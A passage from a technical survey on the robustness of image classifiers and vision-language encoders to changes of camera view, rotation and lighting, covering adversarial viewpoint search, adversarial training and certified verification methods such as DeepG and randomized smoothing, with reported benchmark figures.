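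Their attack is almost EOT in reverse. EOT fixes the distribution of views and optimizes the object's appearance, while ViewFool leaves the object alone and optimizes the distribution of views:

$$\max_{p(v)} \; \mathbb{E}_{v \sim p(v)}\left[L(f(R(v)), y)\right] + \lambda H(p(v)).$$

Here $v$ holds three camera angles and three shifts, $R(v)$ is the rendered picture, and $H$ is the entropy, which is larger when the distribution is more spread out. Without the entropy term, the best distribution would shrink to a single view. That view might fail in practice, because nobody can place a camera exactly and the rendering contains small errors.

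Calculating the gradient through the renderer would have taken over 300 gigabytes of memory for one 400-by-400-pixel picture. Dong and colleagues instead rendered 50 random views from the current distribution and shifted the distribution towards those with a high loss. Averaging over a region should also make the search less likely than ordinary gradient ascent to stop at a small local peak.

They tested 100 synthetic objects. The classifier ResNet-50 misclassified 54% of random views and 89% of views from the learned distributions. They then filmed eight real objects from around the predicted positions. The classifier was wrong in 81% to 100% of frames for seven of them and never wrong for the eighth, an orange, which looks much the same from every side. The figure for each real object comes from 100 frames of one video, so the 800 frames should be counted as tests of eight objects rather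 than as separate trials.

*Towards Viewpoint-Invariant Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* (Ruan, Dong and colleagues, 2023) uses this attack to train classifiers. Its method, viewpoint-invariant adversarial training (VIAT), alternates between finding harmful views and training the classifier on them together with ordinary photographs. Harmful views tend to lie in several separate regions, so VIAT learns a mixture of 15 distributions of views for each object instead of a single distribution.

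The search is expensive. With 900 training objects, 50 updates and 100 sampled views per update, the first round alone takes about 4.5 million renderings. In later rounds, Ruan and colleagues updated only one object per class and sometimes let objects in the same class share their harmful views. They tested on new objects from the same 100 classes:

| Classifier | Training | Ordinary photographs | Harmful views |
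|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Standard | 85.60% | 8.98% |
| ResNet-50 | Random views added | 85.82% | 33.52% |
| ResNet-50 | VIAT | 85.70% | 59.61% |
| ViT-B/16 | Standard | 92.88% | 29.10% |
| ViT-B/16 | Random views added | 92.78% | 67.34% |
| ViT-B/16 | VIAT | 92.56% | 83.13% |

Accuracy on ordinary photographs hardly changed, perhaps because the training used 32 of them for every harmful view. Training on random views, without any search, gave about half of VIAT's improvement for ResNet-50 and 70% for ViT-B/16.

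The gains were much smaller outside these renderings. On CO3D, the collection of objects filmed from all around, VIAT raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 64.68% to 66.04%. On ObjectNet, which contains objects in unusual poses, accuracy rose from 35.92% to 37.39%. Neither dataset is limited to the most harmful views, so there was less to gain, but the classifier still got at least a third of the images in each wrong. Much of what it learned may have been specific to synthetic objects.

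Ruan and colleagues also report that VIAT scored 75.49% on ImageNet-V+, their set of 100,000 harmful views, while the best of 40 standard models scored 29.37%. This comparison is probably unfair, because ImageNet-V+ appears to show the same 1,000 objects that they collected for VIAT, and they trained VIAT on nine-tenths of those objects.

None of these experiments trained models against changes of lighting. The objectives would be the same, but $t$ would include brightness or the position of a lamp. Brightness and contrast add only two parameters, so worst-of-$k$ sampling should be practical. Moving a lamp around an object is harder, because a standard NeRF stores the colours as the camera recorded them and has no separate light to move.

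### Vision-language models and scale

Larger models cope better with unusual views. *Omniview-Tuning* (Ruan, Dong and colleagues, 2024) measured this for CLIP-family models, which learn from captioned pictures to represent an image and its description as similar lists of numbers, called embeddings. The small models below have about 150 million parameters and the large ones about 430 million.

| Model | Photographs from 100 ImageNet classes | Harmful views (ImageNet-V+) | Gap in points |
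|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP, small | 81.1% | 37.1% | 44.0 |
| OpenCLIP, large | 86.8% | 53.2% | 33.6 |
| MetaCLIP, small | 80.7% | 41.0% | 39.7 |
| MetaCLIP, large | 88.3% | 66.4% | 21.9 |

Scale therefore narrowed the gap but didn't close it. Training data also seems to matter, since the two large models have the same size and architecture but differ by 13 points on harmful views. These models date from 2024 or earlier, so we can't tell from the figures how the far larger models of 2026 handle unusual views. Lee and colleagues' robot experiments from 2026 are more recent evidence that the problem remains for perturbations made to survive transformations.

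VIAT is too slow for models of this kind. Ruan and colleagues put its cost at about 400 hours on a graphics processor for ResNet-50 and only 1,000 objects. Their alternative, Omniview-Tuning, uses 4.6 million pictures of about 95,000 objects, prepared in advance, and needs no rendering during training. It combines the ideas behind worst-of-$k$ training and the invariance penalty:

$$\min \; L_{\text{caption}} + \lambda \sum_i \sum_{j \in O_i} \max\big(d(z_{ij}, c_i) + m,\; 0\big).$$

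$L_{\text{caption}}$ is the usual loss for matching pictures with captions. The embedding of view $j$ of object $i$ is $z_{ij}$, and $c_i$ is a weighted average of the embeddings of all views of that object. The set $O_i$ contains the five views furthest from this average, $d$ is the distance between embeddings, and $m$ is a margin. Training pulls only these five views towards the average, to avoid disturbing the rest of what the model has learned. It also adjusts only a few million added parameters.

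Ruan and colleagues describe the original performance as preserved. Their detailed results are more mixed:

| Model | Change on ImageNet-V+ | Mean change on three other viewpoint tests | Change on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP, small | +22.4 | +5.3 | −10.8 |
| OpenCLIP, large | +16.6 | +6.4 | −4.5 |
| MetaCLIP, small | +13.8 | +3.2 | −5.9 |
| MetaCLIP, large | +9.0 | −0.5 | −0.1 |

All figures are in percentage points. The gains were much larger on ImageNet-V+, possibly because the training data included the object collection from which that test apparently comes. The strongest model improved on one of the other three tests and did worse on two. Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs rose for three of these four models, but the training also used ImageNet photographs, so CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes, is a better check for lost abilities.

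### Robustness to small pixel changes does not carry over

Adversarial training against small pixel perturbations has given networks little protection against changes of view. Engstrom and colleagues tested networks trained this way on their grid of rotations and shifts. On CIFAR-10, worst-case accuracy was 6.02%, compared with 2.80% after standard training, and accuracy on untransformed images was 12 points lower. On handwritten digits, pixel training reduced worst-case accuracy from 26.02% to 1.20%. When they combined rotations and shifts with pixel perturbations, accuracy fell by roughly the sum of the two separate drops. Dong and colleagues also found that pixel training gave poor results on harmful camera views.

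The same thing happened in a vision-language model. LLaVA is a language model that receives pictures through a CLIP image encoder. Ruan and colleagues replaced this encoder with versions trained in different ways and counted how often LLaVA's captions named the right object, using their strictest criterion:

| Image encoder in the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA | Ordinary pictures | Harmful views |
|---|---|---|
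| Original CLIP | 44.1% | 20.4% |
| TeCoA, trained against pixel perturbations | 41.9% | 8.7% |
| FARE, trained against pixel perturbations | 42.1% | 12.7% |
| Omniview-Tuning | 43.5% | 26.4% |

The two pixel-trained encoders lost about two points on ordinary pictures but 8 to 12 points on harmful views. Using a larger language model made little difference. The 13-billion-parameter version of LLaVA, with the original encoder, named the right object in 21.2% of harmful views.

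## Proving that a prediction survives a range of transformations

Training makes errors under rotation rarer but can't rule them out, and a test on a grid or a random sample of angles can miss a failure that lies between them. A certificate is a proof that a model's prediction for one picture $x$ stays the same for every transformation in a stated range:

$$f(t_\theta(x)) = y \quad \text{for every } \theta \in [a, b].$$

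If there are finitely many transformed pictures, as with shifts by whole pixels, a tester can try them all. Angles are continuous, so a proof also needs a limit on how much the output can change between the angles tried. Some researchers calculate bounds on the network's output over a whole interval of angles. Others replace the network's output with its average over random transformations, because that average can only change gradually.

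The usual measure is certified accuracy, the share of test images that the model classifies correctly and for which the proof succeeds. If a proof fails, the image may still be safe, because the bounds may have been too loose.

### Why rotation is harder than a pixel budget

Under a pixel budget, every pixel can vary independently by up to $\varepsilon$, so the allowed pictures form a simple box. In a rotation, one number controls all the pixels. The value of pixel $(i, j)$ in the rotated picture is

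$$p_{ij}(\theta) = I\left(T_\theta^{-1}(i, j)\right),$$

where $T_\theta^{-1}$ finds the point in the original picture that lands on this pixel, and the interpolation $I$ blends the four pixels around that point. The point's coordinates involve sines and cosines, and the blending multiplies horizontal and vertical weights, so the pixel's value is a non-linear function of the angle.

One could find each pixel's lowest and highest value over the range of rotations and treat these intervals as a box. The box contains every rotated picture, but also many pictures that no rotation produces. Suppose one pixel brightens from 0 to 1 over the range while its neighbour darkens from 1 to 0, and they always add up to 1. The box also allows both to be black or both to be white. With hundreds of such pixels, most pictures in the box look like noise, and the proof fails if the network misclassifies any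 of them.

An ordinary pixel budget is looser still. If rotation turns even one black pixel white, $\varepsilon$ must be 1, which allows every possible picture. Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026) likewise argue in *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* that a budget large enough to contain the transformed pictures gives bounds too loose to prove robustness.

### DeepG: straight-line bounds on each pixel

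Balunović, Baader and colleagues (2019), in *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks*, preserved the link between the pixels and the angle. Their system, DeepG, plots each pixel's value against the angle and encloses the curve between two straight lines. If the values in the example with two neighbouring pixels change at a steady rate, the lines match them exactly and exclude the all-black and all-white cases.

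1. Split the range of angles into smaller intervals, and treat each one separately.
2. Compute the pixel's value at some random angles in the interval. Find the line that is as close as possible to these values on average without rising above any of them. This is a provisional lower bound, and the upper bound works the same way.
3. Correct for the angles between the samples, where the line may rise above the curve. If the amount by which it does so changes at a rate of at most $L$, then its value anywhere in an interval of width $w$ is at most its value at the centre plus $Lw/2$. DeepG keeps dividing the intervals with the highest bounds until the remaining uncertainty is below a chosen tolerance, then lowers the line by the largest possible violation.
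4. Pass the bounds through the network layer by layer, enclosing each neuron's output between linear functions of the previous layer. The proof succeeds for this interval if the lowest possible score of the correct class is above the highest possible score of every other class.

The certificate holds only if the proof succeeds for every interval.

Balunović and colleagues illustrate this with one pixel of a handwritten digit and angles from 0 to $\pi/4$. At angles of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7 radians, the pixel's values are 0.98, 0.97, 0.92, 0.79 and 0.44. The best linear lower bound for these samples is $1.07 - 0.9\theta$, which touches the first and last of them. This bound isn't valid over the whole range, because it gives 1.07 at $\theta = 0$ and pixel values can't exceed 1. DeepG calculates a largest violation of 0.08, with a tolerance of 0.02, and so lowers the line by 0.1 to $0.97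 - 0.9\theta$.

They tested DeepG on 100 images per data set, using MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10. The percentages below are shares of the images that the network classified correctly without any transformation:

| Data | Transformations | Fooled by 100 random tries | Certified with interval bounds | Certified with DeepG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Rotation ±30° | 0.0% | 7.1% | 87.8% |
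| MNIST | Shifts of up to 2 pixels each way | 1.0% | 0.0% | 77.0% |
| MNIST | Rotation ±5°, scale ±5%, contrast ±5%, brightness ±0.01 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 34.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Rotation ±10° | 10.8% | 28.4% | 87.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | Rotation ±2°, shearing ±2% | 5.6% | 0.0% | 54.2% |

For CIFAR-10 rotations of up to 10°, only 1.4% of images were neither fooled nor certified. In the third row, 66% of images were neither fooled nor certified, so the low certified share there is weak evidence that the network is vulnerable.

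Such percentages can be shares of different totals. Later papers also report the CIFAR-10 rotation result as 65% (65 of all 100 images) and as 62.5% (87.8% multiplied by the network's overall accuracy of 71.2%).

Training also affects how many images DeepG can certify. Balunović and colleagues trained an MNIST network on randomly shifted digits. Random shifts then fooled it on 4.0% of images, but DeepG certified only 46.5%. Adding adversarial training against pixel perturbations raised the certified share to 77.0%. They explain that the slack in the bounds resembles pixel noise. Pixel training gives little protection against rotation, but it can make the protection gained from other training easier to prove.

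On a larger network with 312,000 neurons, DeepG certified 91.1% of correctly classified images for rotations of up to 2°. Each image took 528 seconds on average, including about 25 seconds to compute the pixel bounds.

### Faster bounds, and training for them

In *Certified geometric robustness*, Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026) sped up DeepG with two changes that suit graphics processors. They proved that the best provisional line always touches at least one sample, so their Super-DeepG tries the samples in turn instead of running a general-purpose solver. It also checks a fixed set of equal subintervals simultaneously instead of dividing intervals one by one.

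DeepG and Super-DeepG both certified 98 of 100 MNIST images for rotations of up to 30°. DeepG took 210.72 seconds per image and Super-DeepG took 0.40, making it 526 times faster. Some of the speedup comes from hardware, since DeepG ran on an ordinary processor and Super-DeepG ran on a graphics card.

When the intervals were widened to 6°, both versions certified only 86 images. The other 12 were also safe, but the bounds were too loose to prove it. A faster method can therefore also improve certified accuracy, because it makes narrower intervals practical. *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (2024) took the opposite approach, using several line segments per pixel. According to Cohen and colleagues, it certified 91 images with intervals of 6°, at 28.3 seconds per image.

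Yang, Laurel and colleagues (2022), a different group from the one that studied invariance penalties, returned to boxes in *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations* but made the intervals extremely narrow. The interpolation weights depend on the angle and the image size but not on the picture, so their verifier computes the weights once for each interval and reuses them for every image. It also skips the weights that are zero, which are typically more than 99% of the total.

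This is fast enough to use during training. At each step, they draw a random transformation $\theta$ and minimize

$$\kappa \, \ell\left(f(t_\theta(x)), y\right) + (1 - \kappa)\, \ell\left(\hat{f}(t_{[\theta - \nu,\, \theta + \nu]}(x)), y\right).$$

The first term is the ordinary loss on the transformed picture. In the second term, $\hat{f}$ combines the lowest possible score of the correct class with the highest possible scores of the other classes over a small interval around $\theta$. The weight $\kappa$ sets the balance between the two terms. This trains the network to be both accurate and easy to certify.

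They certified 94.2% of all 10,000 MNIST test images for rotations of up to 30°, taking 0.00045 seconds per image. For the third set of transformations in the DeepG table, they certified 92.6%, compared with 34% for DeepG. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes of small photographs, their larger network classified 32.2% of unrotated images correctly, and they certified 17.4% for rotations of up to 5°.

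They also certified a network that predicts a car's steering angle from a picture of the road. With ordinary training and rotations of up to 2°, the certified range of outputs was 180° wide, so the proof ruled out no steering angle. Certified training narrowed the range to 5.43° and reduced the average error on unrotated pictures from 6.07° to 5.36°.

The fast verifier depends on this special training. Cohen and colleagues tested the verifier on a CIFAR-10 network trained without it, for rotations of up to 10°. Certified accuracy levelled off at 23% no matter how finely they split the range, while Super-DeepG reached 65%.

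### Averaging over random transformations

Randomized smoothing needs no bounds inside the network. The defender builds a new classifier $g$ that transforms the picture many times at random and outputs the class that the original network $f$ chooses most often. Many randomized defences also take a vote, but without a proof. The proof for smoothing requires that applying the transformation with parameter $\gamma$ and then with $\beta$ gives the same picture as applying it once with $\gamma + \beta$. Brightness changes meet this condition if pixel values have no upper or lower limit.

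Let $\beta$ follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$. Suppose $f$ chooses class $A$ with probability at least $p_A$, and any other class with probability at most $p_B$. An attacker who first transforms the picture by $\gamma > 0$ only moves the mean of the distribution from 0 to $\gamma$.

The defender knows how often $f$ chooses $A$, but not for which values of $\beta$. In the worst case, $f$ chooses $A$ exactly where the shift removes the most probability, which is at the lowest values of $\beta$. These are the values below $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. After the shift, the probability of $A$ is

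$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \frac{\gamma}{\sigma}\right).$$

The worst case for the runner-up is that $f$ chooses it at the highest values of $\beta$, where the shift adds the most probability. Its probability then rises to

$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_B) + \frac{\gamma}{\sigma}\right).$$

Class $A$ still wins as long as the first expression is larger than the second, which gives

$$|\gamma| < \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right).$$

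The right-hand side is the certified radius. With $\sigma = 0.2$, $p_A = 0.99$ and $p_B = 0.01$, it is $0.1 \times (2.326 + 2.326) \approx 0.47$. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, the vote would stay the same for any shift of up to 0.47 in either direction.

Random draws can support a proof here because the certificate applies to the vote, not to $f$. If $f$ fails in a very narrow band of brightness levels, the vote hardly changes. The draws only have to provide safe bounds on $p_A$ and $p_B$. If all of 1,000 draws give class $A$, then $p_A$ is at least 0.9931 with 99.9% confidence, and the radius for $\sigma = 0.2$ is 0.49. With 100,000 unanimous draws, the radius would be 0.76, so a hundred times as much computation increases it by only about half.

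Li, Rimanic and colleagues (2020) worked out versions for several other transformations in *TSS* (Transformation-Specific Smoothing). When two contrast changes are applied in turn, their factors multiply, so *TSS* writes each factor as $e^k$, which makes the values of $k$ add. When two Gaussian blurs are applied in turn, their squared radii add. A squared radius can't be negative, so *TSS* uses a distribution over positive values only, which gives a larger certified range.

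On ImageNet, they certified 70.0% of images for brightness changes of up to 40%, and 61.4% for brightness and contrast changes of up to 40% each. An ordinary network had 0.0% accuracy under their adaptive attack, which changed both brightness and contrast. But a real camera cuts off values below black or above white, so darkening an overexposed photograph doesn't bring back the lost detail. Their formula, $e^k(x + b)$, doesn't include this cutoff.

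### When rotations don't add up

Interpolation breaks the addition rule for rotation and scaling. Rotating a digital picture twice by 15° leaves it slightly blurrier than rotating it once by 30°. Rotating a picture back doesn't restore the original either.

In *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing*, Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2020) bounded this discrepancy. Let $E$ be a bound on the Euclidean distance between the picture rotated twice and the picture rotated once by the total angle. They add random pixel noise to copies of each rotated picture and take a vote over the copies, which gives an inner classifier whose answer provably stays the same within a distance $E$. An outer vote over random rotations then follows the addition rule, apart from a small probability that the error exceeds $E$. With 50 rotations and 2,500 noisy copies of each, one ImageNet picture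 takes 125,000 passes through the network.

They distinguish three kinds of guarantee:

- **Heuristic.** The defender ignores the interpolation error. This is quick and may work well, but it proves nothing.
- **Distributional.** The defender certifies the original test images and expects the same success rate on new ones. Certified accuracy from DeepG is also of this kind.
- **Individual.** The defender receives a picture that may already be rotated, and proves that the unknown original would get the same label. Fischer and colleagues do this by bounding all the originals that could have produced the picture.

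The individual guarantee is the most useful for a working camera and the hardest to obtain. Fischer and colleagues obtained it for 81% of MNIST digits that an attacker had rotated by up to 10°, taking about 25 seconds per digit.

For ImageNet rotations of up to 30°, their best distributional result was 16%. They estimated the largest interpolation error from ten random angles instead of bounding it, so this certificate holds only against random rotations. The figures here come from a corrected version of the paper, because a programming error affected those published at the NeurIPS conference.

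Li and colleagues avoided the addition rule for rotation and scaling altogether. They smooth with pixel noise only and check a dense series of angles $\alpha_1, \ldots, \alpha_N$. Pixel noise does add, so the vote at each angle comes with a certified radius, measured as a distance between pictures. Let $R$ be the smallest of these radii. If all the votes agree and every rotated picture in the range is within $R$ of one of the checked pictures, the certificate covers the whole range:

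$$\max_{\alpha} \min_i \|t_\alpha(x) - t_{\alpha_i}(x)\|_2 < R .$$

They bound the left-hand side with a second, finer series of angles and a limit on how fast the distance can change between them, much as DeepG does for single pixels. The finer angles require only rotating the image, not running the network. The bound makes the certificate valid against any rotation in the range, not just random ones.

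CIFAR-10 rotations of up to 10° are the closest thing to a common test:

| Method | Certified accuracy | Time per image | Allowed chance of a wrong certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepG | 65% of 100 images | 78 s | None |
| Super-DeepG | 65% of 100 images | 1.9 s | None |
| Yang and colleagues | 63.2% of 10,000 images | 0.47 s | None |
| Fischer and colleagues | 37% | 144 s | 1% |
| Li and colleagues | 70.6% of 500 images | Under 2 s for the distance bound, plus the noisy passes | 0.1% |

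The methods used different networks and hardware, so small differences mean little. The DeepG time comes from Yang and colleagues' computer. Using 1° intervals, Cohen and colleagues measured 2,390 seconds for DeepG on theirs.

Smoothing works on larger pictures than the other methods. Li and colleagues certified 30.4% of ImageNet images for rotations of up to 30°, and 26.4% for changes of scale of up to 30%. But making a network certifiable can reduce its accuracy. Under adaptive attacks using changes of scale, the ordinary ImageNet network classified 49.8% of images correctly and the smoothed one 36.4%. For rotation they were about equal, at 37.0% and 37.8%. On CIFAR-10, by contrast, smoothing raised accuracy under rotations of up to 30° from 21.4% to 69.4%.

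*GSmooth* (2022) generalizes smoothing to more complex transformations.

### Camera motion

Turning a flat picture is a poor model of a camera that moves past a sign. Durand and colleagues extended the bounding methods to real camera motion for flat objects. Two views of the same flat surface are related by a homography, a 3 by 3 matrix that moves each point of one picture to its place in the other:

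$$H = K\left(R - \frac{1}{d}\, t\, n^\top\right)K^{-1}.$$

The matrix $K$ describes the camera's focal length and image centre. $R$ and $t$ are its rotation and movement, $n$ is the direction the surface faces, and $d$ is its distance. A point $(u_0, v_0)$ moves horizontally to

$$u = \frac{H_{11}u_0 + H_{12}v_0 + H_{13}}{H_{31}u_0 + H_{32}v_0 + H_{33}},$$

and the vertical coordinate has the same denominator. In a flat rotation or rescaling the denominator is always 1. In a change of perspective it varies across the picture, which is why the far edge of a slanted sign looks smaller. If it reaches zero, the pixel's value can jump, and the limit on its rate of change no longer holds. Durand and colleagues therefore extended the calculation of that limit to account for the denominator.

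Their bounds were up to 7% tighter than those of the 2024 method that uses several line segments, and they computed them up to 89% faster. They found systematic weaknesses to changes of perspective in standard benchmark networks, and practical vulnerabilities in a classifier for airport runways. The proof assumes that nothing blocks the view of the surface and that the lens distortion is known. If the camera turns without changing position, the formula no longer depends on distance and the scene doesn't have to be flat.

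Certified ranges for full 3D scenes can be tiny. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) describes MetaRoom, a benchmark that projects dense 3D scans of indoor objects into pictures of 32 by 56 pixels. Its example ranges are ±0.01 mm of camera movement and ±0.00025° of rotation. It would take 500 such ranges to cover one centimetre of movement and 2,000 to cover one degree of rotation.

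*Probabilistic Reachable-Action Verification of Visuomotor Policies via Set-Based Training* (2026) cites smoothing methods designed for camera motion and extends verification from image labels to the actions of robots that steer by camera.

### Shadows, perturbations and larger models

A certificate covers only the transformations in its formula. The formulas for the lighting certificates above change the brightness or contrast of every pixel by the same rule, so they don't cover a shadow across half a sign, glare from a wet surface or a moving lamp. Some of the ranges are also too small to matter in practice. Balunović and colleagues and Yang and colleagues both ran a CIFAR-10 test that allowed brightness changes of 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1, about a quarter of the smallest step in an 8-bit image.

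A larger gap for anyone worried about EOT is that a rotation certificate for a clean stop sign doesn't apply to the same sign with an adversarial sticker. A proof against EOT would have to cover every allowed perturbation together with every view. Li and colleagues certified one such combination on MNIST, with rotations of up to 50°, brightness changes of up to 20%, and perturbations with a Euclidean length of up to 0.05. They reached 96.6%, but the perturbations were small. One of length 0.05, spread evenly over a digit's 784 pixels, changes each pixel by less than half a step on the 0–255 scale. Changing every pixel by 8 steps, the limit in Athalye's guacamole demonstration, would give a length of 0.88.

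An attacker can also use certificates. *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) uses DeepG to prove that an adversarial example keeps working over a range of geometric transformations. An EOT attacker could use such a proof to support a claim of success "at every angle", at least for a digital picture and a network small enough to verify.

Certificates from smoothing also have a small chance of being wrong. If that chance is 0.1% per picture, a camera system that certifies ten pictures a second could issue up to 36 false certificates an hour. Yang and colleagues consider this risk potentially unacceptable for self-driving cars and prefer bounds that hold with certainty. The defender can reduce the risk by taking more samples, but this requires more computation for every prediction.

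Both approaches are hard to apply to large models. The bounding methods have handled networks of up to a few hundred thousand neurons, on small pictures. Smoothing needs only the network's answers, so it could in principle work with a large vision-language model that chooses from a fixed list of labels. But at a tenth of a second per pass, the 125,000 passes that Fischer and colleagues used for one ImageNet picture would take about three and a half hours.
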